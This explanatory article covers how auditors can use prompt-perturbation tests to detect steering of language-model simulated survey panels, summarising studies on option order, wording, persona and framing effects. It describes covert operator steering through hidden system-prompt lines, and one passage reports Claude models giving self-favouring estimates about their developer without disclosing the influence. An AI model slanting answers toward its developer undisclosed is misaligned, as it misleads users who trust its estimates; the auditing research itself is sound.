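# Prompt-sensitivity testing to detect steering of language-model simulated citizens

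## What is a simulated citizen, and what counts as steering one?

A simulated citizen is a language model that answers questions as a particular person, real or invented, because a prompt tells it to. The prompt might describe a 68-year-old retired bus driver who rents a flat near the station and votes in most elections. Researchers and polling firms write hundreds or thousands of these descriptions, have the model answer the same question as each person, and report the results as percentages, much as they would for a survey of people. They use the method because it is cheaper and faster than surveying people. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026), written for the survey firm Verasight, estimates that roughly 0.5 to 2 per cent of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts.

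Whoever runs a simulated panel also writes the prompts that define its respondents. One added line can shift the answers of a thousand respondents at once, and readers can't tell from the published percentage whether that line was an innocent rewording or an attempt to get a particular result. Prompt-sensitivity testing means changing the prompt on purpose and measuring how far the answers move. Auditors would like to use it to detect deliberate steering.

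### How a panel is made

The method goes back to *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023). The researchers used GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) to simulate participants in real surveys, chiefly the 2012, 2016 and 2020 waves of the American National Election Studies. For each participant, they wrote a short first-person backstory from that person's survey data (ideology, party, race, sex, income, age) and let the model continue the text. They called the resulting set of simulated subjects, one for each human participant, a "silicon sample".

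The backstories correct for the unrepresentative mix of people in a model's training text. Let V be an answer and B a backstory. Without an assigned backstory, a model gives answer V at an overall rate of P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backstories, where P(B) reflects who wrote the text on the internet. Silicon sampling keeps the model's P(V | B) but takes P(B) from a representative survey. This works only if the model's P(V | B) resembles that of real people with that background, a property that Argyle and colleagues named algorithmic fidelity.

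In current panels, the operator writes a *persona prompt* for each simulated citizen, describing the person the model is to answer as, and adds a question with its answer options. The model assigns probabilities to possible continuations, and the probabilities of the possible answers make up its *response distribution*. The operator can draw from that distribution several times, and each draw under unchanged conditions is a *replicate*. The operator then combines the answers into the panel's figure, Σ wᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of yes answers among citizen i's replicates and wᵢ is that citizen's weight in the population. For example, two equally weighted citizens with shares of 0.8 and 0.3 give 55 per cent.

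Morris and colleagues describe a full procedure of this kind. They sampled 1,000 adult citizens from US census microdata and assigned each one a party, an ideology and a 2024 vote, using statistical models they had fitted to about 15,000 real interviews. They then had GPT-5.4 state a probability for every option of 16 questions, without drawing replicates, and weighted the output to match the population. The panel missed real survey results by 2.1 points on approval of Donald Trump and by 12.8 points on awareness of recent events in Venezuela. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 cut the average error from 6.8 points to 6.7. The poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne explains in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) that extra respondents are only extra draws from the same model and add no information about the public.

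Results from panels like this already appear in public debate. Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) reports that 88 per cent of Americans view maternal mortality as a serious problem and that 78.8 per cent support more federal money to address it. The firm Aaru produced these figures by simulating thousands of individuals. The summary of findings states that Aaru's approach avoids bias, but it does not name the model or include the persona prompts or question wording. A news item, Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026), repeated the finding that most people trust their own doctors and nurses, and an editor's note later added that Aaru is an AI simulation firm.

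Other organisations use the method cautiously. Gallup has built simulated respondents from in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of its panel, but Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, rule out using them for Gallup's published population estimates. GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, tests draft announcements on simulated Singaporeans, but its *Before It Goes Public* warns officials that the personas do not represent public opinion. In research, silicon samples have spread through psychology, economics, sociology and marketing, according to *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025).

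The Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) found that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly, and are wrong especially often for Republicans and Black adults. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that in 14 Senate races in 2026, synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day (both figures are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight). But a panel's accuracy doesn't show whether it was steered, since a panel can be this far off without any tampering and a steered panel could reach the right figure by luck.

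### The parts of a configuration, and who sees them

D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) point out in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* that answers from a simulated panel depend on the model, its version, the prompt and the generation settings, so nobody can infer a sample's quality from the model's general abilities. A *configuration* is everything that produces an answer. It has six parts, and different people see different ones.

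| Part | What it settles | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which trained model answers | The provider; the operator sees a name and perhaps a date |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that apply to every question | Provider and operator each see their own part; readers see neither |
| Persona prompt | Who the model is to answer as | The operator; readers only if the operator publishes it |
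| Question text | The wording, the options and their order | The operator and the client; readers often, but not always |
| Sampling settings | How much randomness, how many replicates | The operator |
| Combining rule | Weights, handling of refusals, any adjustment | The operator |

The provider here is the company that trains and serves the model, and the operator is the firm that runs the panel on it.

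The *system prompt* deserves the most suspicion. *AISPA* (2026), a paper on auditing system prompts, calls them the primary lever by which developers turn a general model into a specific product. The provider writes the first instructions, the operator adds to them, and a subcontractor may add more. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position is Power* that most parties see only their own contribution, so in some supply chains nobody is well placed to know the complete set of instructions. An operator could therefore publish its own system prompt in good faith and still leave out text that affects the answers.

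Asking the model to recite its instructions does not solve this problem. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reports that most providers keep their system prompts confidential and tell the model to do the same. It also stresses how quickly the prompts can change. Retraining a model takes time, whereas an edit to a system prompt takes effect at once, and xAI revised the prompt of its chatbot Grok several times within one week of July 2025. An auditor who inspects a panel therefore learns little about the panel that answers a few days later.

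### Why answers move

Suppose a council commissions a panel of simulated residents and asks them whether the town should close its centre to cars. The share of yes answers can differ between two runs for several unrelated reasons.

One cause of variation in the answers is chance. A simulated shopkeeper with a 60 per cent probability of saying yes will say no in about four replicates out of ten. Most of this variation cancels out across a panel. If 1,000 equally weighted residents each answer once, independently, the standard deviation of the yes share is at most 1.6 percentage points. Further replicates reduce the variation due to chance, but not the variation from other causes.

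A *perturbation* is a deliberate change to the prompt, made to see whether the answer shifts. A *meaning-preserving change* is a perturbation that should not alter a considered answer, such as listing "no" before "yes" or writing "keep cars out of the centre" instead of "close the centre to cars". *Fragility* is the unintended shift in answers that such changes cause, and it can be large. Deciding which changes count as meaning-preserving takes judgement. "Make the centre car-free" describes the same policy but sounds more pleasant, and human residents might well respond to that difference.

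The operator wants answers to vary with the persona. If a student who cycles everywhere replaces the shopkeeper, the answer should change. Argyle and colleagues print a sample in which a conservative "strong Republican" describes Democrats as liberal, socialist, communist and atheist, while a liberal "strong Democrat" describes them as liberal, young, female and poor. Without this persona effect, a panel would be one respondent repeated. But the effect can be too large or too small. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that Pew's simulated respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. Morris and colleagues found the reverse for party, with simulated Republicans and Democrats both too close to an even split. So an auditor cannot assume that a gap between groups is too wide or too narrow without checking the panel in question.

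A model can also acquire a lean in training that no one asked for. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) compared nine models' predictions of Kamala Harris's favourability in the 2024 US presidential campaign with real polls. All nine models overestimated it, the median by roughly 10 to 15 points. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models estimate, for a user thinking of investing in a named company, how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias. Nobody had instructed Claude to favour Anthropic, and it mostly didn't disclose the influence. These were the models' own estimates, not answers in persona, so they don't show how much of a lean remains when a model plays a citizen.

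This kind of lean differs from fragility because it can persist under every paraphrase, and from steering because nobody chose it. It doesn't show up as movement while the configuration stays the same, but it does show up when the operator changes models or when someone compares the panel with real people.

*Steering* means setting the configuration in order to move answers in a chosen direction. There are documented cases of this. For example, an operator might add a hidden sentence to the system prompt saying that residents of this town care above all about clean air. An operator also steers by trying twenty harmless wordings and keeping the one with the most yeses, which exploits the model's sensitivity to wording. Choosing a model for its lean, or training one to have it, is steering too.

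An operator could also steer the panel through the combining rule. In one variant of their panel, Morris and colleagues shift all the simulated people's probabilities together until the overall figure is halfway between its original value and the model's separate estimate of national opinion. They do this openly, to improve accuracy. An operator who wanted a particular result could use the same arithmetic with that result in place of the national estimate.

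### One rise, several explanations

Suppose the share in favour of closing the centre rises by six points between the spring and autumn panels. A copy-editor may have tidied the question, the provider may have updated the model over the summer to a version with a different lean, or someone at the operator who knew what the council hoped to hear may have added an instruction. Any of these can produce the same six-point rise from the same personas.

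Steering differs from other influences on a simulated citizen's answers because it is intentional, and a test shows only the answers. Even the full text of a configuration may not reveal the intention, because a copy-editor could write exactly the same paraphrase that someone else picked from twenty for the answers it produced. A record of the other nineteen would distinguish the two cases.

An auditor therefore has to ask questions that answers and records can settle. A *sensitivity audit* does this with a planned set of perturbations and a rule, fixed beforehand, for interpreting the results. Where possible, the auditor compares the panel with a trusted *reference configuration*, such as the same persona prompts and question on a model whose version and system prompt are known. The auditor can then ask three questions about the six points.

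The first question is whether the shifts in a result exceed harmless variation. Repeated runs of the same prompt show how much the result varies by chance, and changes that preserve the prompt's meaning show how much it varies because the simulation is sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. The auditor also needs a *tolerance*, the largest shift in a result that the auditor will accept without further inquiry.

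The next question is whether the answers shift in a consistent direction. Careless rewording would probably push some answers one way and some the other. If the answers to eight questions about traffic all move towards fewer cars, that needs an explanation. The explanation may be innocent, since a new model with a different lean could also cause this.

The last question is whether anyone can explain the rise. If the copy-editor's change caused it, restoring the old wording should make it disappear. If the model update caused it, the old version should reproduce the spring figure, provided the company still offers that version. A hidden instruction is harder to test, because the person best able to restore the old prompt may be the person who changed it. If no explanation checks out, an auditor has good reason to demand the system prompt and its edit history, but does not yet have proof that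 anyone steered the panel.

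## How far do answers move when only option order or wording changes?

Auditors have to allow for far more harmless variation in some models than in others. Some models give exactly the same answers to most questions when the option order or wording changes. In others, reversing the option order alone shifts answers by a fifth of the answer scale.

### Ten changes to 62 questions

In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) asked nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. The questions covered subjects such as trust in people, confidence in institutions and the importance of family, with answers on scales of three to ten points. The researchers then asked each question again in ten altered versions. Four versions changed the answer options by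 reversing the list, removing "don't know", adding or removing a middle option, or appending a plea that the answer was very important to their research. Five changed the question itself, with three kinds of typing error, synonyms for five of the words, or a full paraphrase. The tenth combined a paraphrase with a reversed list.

Some of these changes alter the question's meaning. Removing "don't know" limits what a respondent can say, and adding a middle option gives undecided respondents a new answer to choose. Reversals, typing errors, synonyms and paraphrases are fairer tests of fragility, although a second model (Gemini-1.5-Flash) wrote the synonyms and paraphrases. The researchers checked these by hand but acknowledge that some may have changed the meaning.

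The middle-option change came in two versions, so there were 12 conditions including the original. With 25 replicates of each, there were 9 × 62 × 12 × 25 = 167,400 interviews. The prompt included an instruction to pick one option and return only its label, but no persona, so the results describe the models and not simulated citizens. All nine models date from 2024 and are several generations old, so their percentages are better evidence of what can go wrong than of what will happen in a panel today.

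### Consistency and robustness

Rupprecht and colleagues distinguish consistency from robustness. A model is consistent if it gives the same answer each time it receives the same prompt, and robust if its response distribution stays the same when the prompt changes. They measure consistency with entropy and robustness with Kullback-Leibler divergence.

Suppose a simulated shopkeeper answers a yes/no question 25 times and says yes in 15 replicates and no in 10, a distribution of 0.6 and 0.4. Entropy measures how mixed the answers are:

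H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ = −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) ≈ 0.97 bits

An even split between two options gives the maximum entropy, 1 bit. If the shopkeeper had said yes all 25 times, the entropy would be 0.

Now suppose that the options appear in reverse order and the shopkeeper says yes in 20 of 25 replicates, a distribution of 0.8 and 0.2. Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the original distribution P with the new distribution Q:

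D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ) = 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.15 bits

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical. Swapping P and Q changes its value (to 0.13 here), and it becomes infinite if an option received some answers in P but none in Q, which happens easily with 25 replicates. Rupprecht and colleagues largely avoid these problems by reporting the share of questions with a divergence of exactly zero, meaning that the answers fell in the same proportions before and after the change.

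A model can give perfectly consistent answers to a repeated prompt and still be highly sensitive to option order. If it answers yes all 25 times with one order and no all 25 times with the other, its entropy is zero in both conditions, even though the order completely determined its answer. Repeating the prompt without changing the order cannot reveal this.

The nine models differed widely in how often their answers stayed exactly the same, and in their average entropy on ten-point questions:

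| Model | Unchanged after reversed options | Unchanged after paraphrase | Unchanged after both | Entropy, original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 69% | 55% | 24% | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 53% | 45% | 0.00 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 53% | 53% | 48% | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 66% | 44% | 0.13 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 47% | 29% | 29% | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32% | 44% | 40% | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1.40 |
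| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 16% | 10% | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 2% | 0% | 1.94 |

The researchers conclude that larger models are generally more robust. This roughly holds within the Llama family, but Mistral-7B kept its answers on 68 per cent of questions with the option order reversed, more than a Llama model ten times its size. An auditor therefore can't infer robustness from a model's size. Testing one change at a time would also miss combined effects. Gemini-1.5-Pro kept its answers on most questions after a reversal and on most after a paraphrase, but on only 24 per cent after both together.

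Some of the instability is due to chance. The test counts any difference between two sets of 25 replicates as a change, so a model with mixed answers will often fail it even when the perturbation has no effect. If the true probability of a yes is 60 per cent, two sets of replicates from the same prompt will contain equal numbers of yeses only about one time in nine. The low scores of the small Llama models, which have the highest entropy, therefore reflect both chance and fragility. Comparing two sets of replicates from the original prompt would have shown how much of the instability was due to chance. Chance explains much less for Mistral-7B, Phi-3.5-mini and Yi-1.5-6B, whose replicates almost never disagreed on the ten-point questions.

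### Positions and labels

When Rupprecht and colleagues reversed the list of options, moving the first option to the end, all nine models chose that option more often. The increase ranged from 5 per cent to more than twentyfold in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers had expected the models to prefer options at the top.

Reversing the options also moved "don't know" from the end of the list to the front. In Llama-3.1-8B, the combined share of "don't know" and invalid answers fell from 19 per cent to 2 per cent overall, and from 51 per cent to zero on questions about elections. On the election questions, a pollster who counts only respondents with an opinion would therefore be using about half the panel with the original order and all of it with the reversed order.

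Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) had earlier found, in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, that labels matter too. They put US census questions to dozens of models, which tended to choose whichever answer was labelled A. When the researchers randomised the order so that each answer took each label equally often, the models' answers moved closer to an even split across the options.

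Suppose that 40 per cent of a model's answers go to whichever of two options comes last, and that the other 60 per cent split 70 to 30 in favour of yes regardless of order. With yes last, the yes share is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82 per cent. With yes first, it is 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 per cent. Rotating the options and averaging gives 62 per cent, which no longer depends on the order but is 8 points closer to an even split than the 70 per cent among answers unaffected by position. If all the answers depended on position, the average would be exactly 50 per cent, which a reader could easily mistake for a divided public. An operator who rotates options should therefore publish the result for each order as well as the average.

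Giving the model a persona doesn't necessarily make its answers less sensitive to option order. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, told Phi-3-mini, a small model, to answer 193 World Values Survey questions as a member of one of ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives. They drew 500 answers to each question and reversed the scale for half of them. On a common scale from 0 to 1, the answers averaged about 0.47 in the original order and 0.26 in the reversed order. The gap was between 0.17 and 0.23 for every group, and answers always shifted toward the later options. On a yes/no question, a shift of this size would be about 20 percentage points.

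The persona affected these averages much less than the order did. In the original order, simulated liberals averaged 0.48 and simulated conservatives 0.44. These averages may understate the persona's effect, because the two groups may differ in opposite directions on different questions, and those differences would cancel out. But the order effect was similar across all ten groups, and it also appeared in a version of the model trained separately for each group. Williams and colleagues therefore attribute it to the underlying model, and suggest that the model's small size may be one reason the effect is so strong.

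### How the operator extracts the answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To get a survey answer, researchers have often looked at the model's probabilities for the first token. If "A" has a probability of 0.3 and "B" has 0.1, they record a preference for A. Argyle and colleagues extracted answers from GPT-3 this way.

Many models would not naturally begin an answer with an option letter. A model about to write "My answer is B" puts most of its probability on "My". The small probabilities left on "A" and "B" may have little to do with the answer it is about to give, and a slight bias toward one label can determine which is larger.

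Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, tested how much the method of generating answers matters. They gave ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, the personas of real respondents to four American and German surveys, and collected 32 million answers by eight methods. They presented each list of options in the original and reversed order, both with and without letter labels, and measured agreement across these four versions with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when the answer is always the same and 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

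In the largest models, with 32 to 70 billion parameters, kappa was 0.27 for first-token probabilities, 0.74 when the model had to output one of the valid options in a fixed format, and 0.76 when it wrote freely and the text was then classified. Changing only how the operator extracts the answer, with the same model and persona, raised agreement from weak to fairly strong. The smallest models reached only 0.18 even with the fixed format.

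Another method is to have the model state a probability for each option, as Morris and colleagues did with GPT-5.4. This method gave a kappa of 0.60 in the largest models Ahnert and colleagues tested, while matching population subgroups' answers better than most other methods. The most accurate method for a panel may therefore not be the most robust.

Ahnert and colleagues add that perfect agreement may be undesirable, because a short persona description leaves a person's answer uncertain. That uncertainty is a good reason to expect replicates to differ, but a weaker reason to accept differences that follow the order of the options. A resident who is torn about a policy should be just as likely to pick a given answer whichever option comes first.

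### Earlier questions and answers

The order of the questions matters as well as the order of the options. If an operator asks several questions in one conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of its input and can influence the next answer.

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) isolated the effect of a first answer on the second in 22 open-weight models. Armstrong prompted each model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey, wrote in the first answer as either yes or no, and measured how the probability of a yes to the second question changed. In a typical pair, the first question was whether chess is a sport and the second was whether chess is mainly a hobby. The two versions of the conversation differed only in the single token of the first answer, so nothing else could have caused the change.

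Across 3,600 pairs of questions, the first answer shifted the second, sometimes towards the same answer and sometimes towards the opposite one. Armstrong traced most of the effect to one direction in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Removing that direction left at most 17 per cent of the effect in any model. In one model, changing only the system prompt reversed how its internal components responded to the earlier answer, so an order effect measured under one system prompt may not carry over to another.

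Asking every question in a fresh conversation, the obvious remedy, also changes the results, and not always for the better. In *QSTN*, a software package for running questionnaires on language models, Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) simulated 7,530 participants in an American election study who had rated their feelings towards social groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The researchers asked the 16 questions in separate conversations, one after another in the same conversation, or all in one prompt.

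Asking the questions together in a single prompt brought Llama-3.3-70B's simulated ratings closest to the real ones. Within population subgroups, the average distance between the two distributions was 13.6 points, compared with 14.7 when the questions were asked separately. On feelings towards gay men and lesbians, including the other questions in the prompt moved the model's ratings towards the middle of the scale, where more of the real answers lay. The effect depended on the model, and one small Gemma model did best with separate questions. Kreutner and colleagues recommend the single prompt as a default but advise testing it for each model and task. An auditor's record of the configuration should include how the operator groups its questions, because regrouping them can change an answer even when the wording stays the same.

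### Evidence from 2026 models

The newest models give nearly the same answers when a survey is rerun, which can make a panel look more stable than it is. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and a 68-item questionnaire about their work. Most items used a five-point scale and the rest a seven-point scale. When the researchers reran the same 30 profiles, the average answer to an item changed by only 0.05 points. Switching the questionnaire from Lithuanian to English, with the same profiles, changed it by 0.26 points.

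The effect of language varied between models, from 0.13 points for GPT-5.4-mini to 0.80 for a version of Grok 4.1 Fast. The items mostly kept their ranking, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two languages, so a report would look stable if it only ranked the items, but not if it gave average scores.

The comparison shows that repeat runs greatly understate how far the answers of current models can move. However, the 0.26 points are not a pure measure of fragility, because translation is a much bigger change than a paraphrase and may alter the meaning of some items. They also don't show how these models respond to a reversed list, which an auditor would have to test on the panel in question.

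Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also split the questionnaire into smaller parts for five of the models. Compared with asking all 68 items at once, using a separate prompt for each instrument moved scores by an average of 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations, depending on the model. Using 12 separate prompts moved them further, by up to 1.26 standard deviations in Llama 4 Maverick. Each prompt repeated the full profile of the simulated person but left out the model's answers to the other prompts.

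### Would people move too?

People are also sensitive to wording. In an American experiment from 1940, interviewers asked half of the respondents whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. Donald Rugg reported in 1941 that 62 per cent of the first group would not allow such speeches, but only 46 per cent of the second would forbid them. The results differ by 16 points, although not allowing speeches is logically the same as forbidding them.

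Earlier questions influence people too. In a December 2008 Pew Research Center poll, 88 per cent of Americans who had just answered a question about George W. Bush's performance as president were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 78 per cent of those who had not. People also tend to favour the early options in a list they read and the last options in a list they hear. Williams and colleagues, citing survey research, describe these order effects as generally modest.

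A defender of simulated panels could therefore argue that some sensitivity is realistic, and that a simulated citizen whose answers never changed would be a poor imitation of a person. This argument is reasonable and testable. If a model reproduces human sensitivity, its answers should change in the same direction as people's, by similar amounts and on the same kinds of question, and should stay the same when people's answers do.

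In 2024, *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, by Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, tested most of these predictions on nine models, including versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. The researchers built 2,578 pairs of questions from Pew surveys. In some pairs, the second version contained a change known to affect people's answers. In others, it contained only typing errors or scrambled letters, which people ignore. The researchers collected 50 answers to each version.

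No model matched the human pattern on all five biases tested. When the order of options changed, four models shifted significantly in the direction seen in written surveys, three shifted the opposite way and two showed no significant change. When the wording switched between "allow" and "forbid", only GPT-3.5 Turbo moved significantly in the human direction. Three Llama 2 models without chatbot training moved the other way, and the remaining five models showed no significant change. All nine models reacted to at least some misspellings. Where both a Llama 2 model and its chatbot version reacted, the chatbot's reaction was on average 68 per cent larger.

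The models also differed from people in which questions their answers moved on. Changes in wording affect people less when they are sure of their opinion, so a realistic simulation's answers should move mostly on questions where the respondent is undecided. Tjuatja and colleagues used entropy to measure how uncertain each model was about each question, and found no consistent relationship between that uncertainty and how far the answers moved.

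However, some of the models' shifts resemble those of people. People often choose a middle option when a survey offers one, and so do models. In tests by Rupprecht and colleagues, offering a middle option on four- and five-point scales moved the average answer closer to the centre in all nine models, by 0.16 to 0.53 points. The models' preference for the last option also resembles that of people who hear a list read aloud, although a twentyfold increase is large.

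The argument from realism fails for the models that researchers have tested this way, because their answers shift as human answers do only in some cases. It could still hold for a newer model. Tjuatja and colleagues compared models with general trends from survey research, not with people who answered the same altered questions, so they couldn't measure how much human and model shifts differ in size. An operator who claims that a panel's sensitivity is realistic could test this by giving two versions of a question to random halves of a human sample and to the simulated panel. The difference between the human halves would also help the operator decide how much movement to accept.

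Even a perfectly realistic order effect would be a problem for the auditor. If simulated residents favour the last option exactly as much as real ones do, an operator can still increase the share who choose its preferred answer by putting that answer last in every question.

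## How far do answers move when the persona is described differently?

A panel's answers about closing the town centre to cars should change when the operator replaces one resident with another, but not when the operator only describes the same resident differently, for example by replacing "You are a 68-year-old retired bus driver" with a list that begins "Age: 68".

Some edits are harder to classify. An added sentence saying that the bus driver cares about nature still describes the same person and may be true, but it gives the model new information. Such edits leave an operator a lot of room to steer the model's answers, because every persona stays accurate.

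### Dividing up the variation

To compare these influences, researchers vary the persona and its wording together and divide the variance of the answers between them. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose a panel has two personas, each described in two ways, with these probabilities of a yes:

| | Described in a sentence | Described in a list | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
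| Student | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Shopkeeper | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Average | 60% | 50% | 55% |

The two persona averages lie 15 points either side of the overall mean of 55, so the persona contributes 15² = 225 to the variance. The two wording averages lie 5 points either side, so the wording contributes 5² = 25. If these effects added up, the student described in a sentence would have a probability of 55 + 15 + 5 = 75 per cent, but the actual figure is 80.

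The extra 5 points are an interaction, meaning the effect of the wording depends on the persona. The list lowers the student's probability by 20 points but does not change the shopkeeper's. Each of the four cells differs from its predicted value by 5 points, which adds another 25 to the variance. The total variance is 275, of which the persona accounts for 82 per cent and the wording and the interaction for 9 per cent each.

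An interaction can completely hide the effect of wording. If the shopkeeper's probability rose from 30 to 50 per cent while the student's fell from 80 to 60, the average would be 55 under both wordings. The share attributed to wording alone would be zero, even though the change in wording moved every answer by 20 points.

Replicate noise changes the shares as well. A single yes/no answer has a variance of p(1 − p), which averages 0.22 over the four cells in the table, or 2,200 in squared percentage points. Adding this to the 275 cuts the persona's share from 82 per cent to 9, although the panel behaves exactly as before. A study with several models has further components, and in a balanced design they add up:

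total variance = persona + wording + model + their interactions + replicate noise

The choice of personas matters just as much. If the two students on the panel had averages 6 points apart instead of 30, the persona would contribute only 3² = 9. With the same wording and interaction effects, and ignoring noise, its share would be 15 per cent.

### Why one study finds 90 per cent and another 1.6

Two 2026 studies appear to disagree about how much personas matter. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to play people with low, moderate or high levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each model filled in an ADHD questionnaire, scored from 0 to 36, and wrote an account of a working day, which other models rated for ADHD symptoms. The researchers presented the same persona content in three formats: ordinary text, ratings on seven-point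 scales, and a reordered paraphrase.

Across 3,473 conversations, the persona accounted for 92.3 per cent of the variance in questionnaire scores, the prompt format for 0.5 per cent and the choice of model for 0.3 per cent. In the ratings of the written accounts, the persona's share was 89.5 per cent and the format's was 0.6 per cent.

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) took 1,000 complaints from American consumers about financial companies. Two models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, with instructions to preserve every fact. The styles combined different ages, levels of education, social positions and places of residence. Another model, Jev, then gave probabilities for three outcomes: no action, a non-monetary remedy or a payment.

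Priest measured how much the probability of a payment varied between versions of the same complaint. Persona effects that appeared with both rewriting models accounted for 1.6 per cent of this variance. The choice of rewriting model accounted for 47 per cent, and option order and noise together accounted for 12 per cent. Another 39 per cent came from the interaction of complaint, persona and rewriting model. This interaction is probably mostly due to paraphrasing, but it could include persona effects that appeared with only one of the two rewriting models.

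Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues told the model to be the person described, then asked about symptoms in the description, so a large persona effect shows that the model followed its instructions. In Priest's study, the model played a bank's complaints assessor, and the persona affected only the customer's writing style. A fair assessor would ignore writing style, so a share close to zero is a good result.

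The personas in *Stable Personas* also covered a much wider range than Priest's. Their average questionnaire scores ran from 1.2 for the low-ADHD persona to 29.0 for the high-ADHD one, more than three quarters of the scale, while Priest's 36 personas all reported the same events.

Finally, the two percentages have different denominators. Priest left out differences between complaints, and therefore most of the effect of the facts. When Priest compared complaints edited to include a documented bank error with complaints edited to blame the customer, the gap in Jev's scores was 75 times the largest gap between personas. If a similar calculation for *Stable Personas* left out the differences between personas, the prompt format would account for 0.5 of the remaining 7.6 percentage points, or nearly 7 per cent.

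Even that figure understates the format's effect, because Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues did not include interactions in their statistical model. The moderate persona averaged 21.1 on the questionnaire when the prompt used ordinary text and 15.1 when it used rating scales, while the high-ADHD persona's average rose from 28.2 to 30.1. The formats differ by only 2 points when averaged over the two personas, but the moderate persona's score fell by 6, a sixth of the scale. This matters for opinion panels because many citizens hold moderate or mixed views.

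The 47 per cent share of variance in Priest's study can make the effect look larger than it is, because the total variance was small. Jev's decisions about payment differed between two versions of the same complaint in only about 3 per cent of pairs. An auditor should therefore ask for shifts in percentage points as well as shares of variance.

The 47 per cent still matters to an auditor who uses a model to write paraphrases, since the results may depend on which model wrote them. Using at least two models would show whether they do. Some paraphrases also changed the facts, despite instructions not to. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged a material change in 3.3 per cent of the rewrites and GPT-5.2 in 11.7 per cent, with little agreement between them. Decisions remained almost as unstable when Priest excluded the flagged rewrites.

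*Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026) varied the wording of the persona separately from the format of the question. It gave small open-weight models 41 personas and about 5,000 multiple-choice questions, many of them factual. Changing the question format destabilized the answers more than changing the persona's wording or the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) did. Which persona scored best also depended on the settings. Factual questions are a poor substitute for opinion questions, so this is weak evidence about panels, but it is a reason to test persona wording and question format separately.

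### Answering as a person or predicting one

Prompts can contain the same facts about a person but set the model different tasks. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared four framings on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, in 13 combinations of language and country. The first prompt contained only the question, in the local language. The second stated that the user came from the country, the third told the model to answer as a person from that country, and the fourth asked it to predict how such a person would answer.

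The researchers measured two things on a scale from 0 to 1. The shift is the distance between an answer and the same model's answer in English with no country mentioned. The gain shows whether the shift brought the answer closer to those of real respondents:

gain = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

Here B is the model's original answer, R its answer under the new framing, H the distribution of human answers and d the distance between them. A negative gain means that the model moved away from the real population. The table gives the average shift, with the gain in brackets:

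| Framing | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | 0.137 (−0.005) | 0.105 (−0.010) | 0.128 (0.012) | 0.128 (−0.034) |
| User from the country | 0.166 (0.007) | 0.150 (0.018) | 0.168 (0.038) | 0.169 (−0.007) |
| Answer as a person from the country | 0.193 (0.031) | 0.192 (0.019) | 0.216 (0.059) | 0.216 (0.020) |
| Predict a person from the country | 0.261 (0.073) | 0.209 (0.019) | 0.238 (0.075) | 0.255 (0.034) |

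For every model, asking for a prediction moved the answers further than asking the model to play the person. For GPT-5.4, the average shift was 0.261 with the prediction framing and 0.193 with the role-play framing. The answers under the two framings must therefore differ by at least 0.068 on average, and the difference could be much larger because the framings can move an answer in opposite directions.

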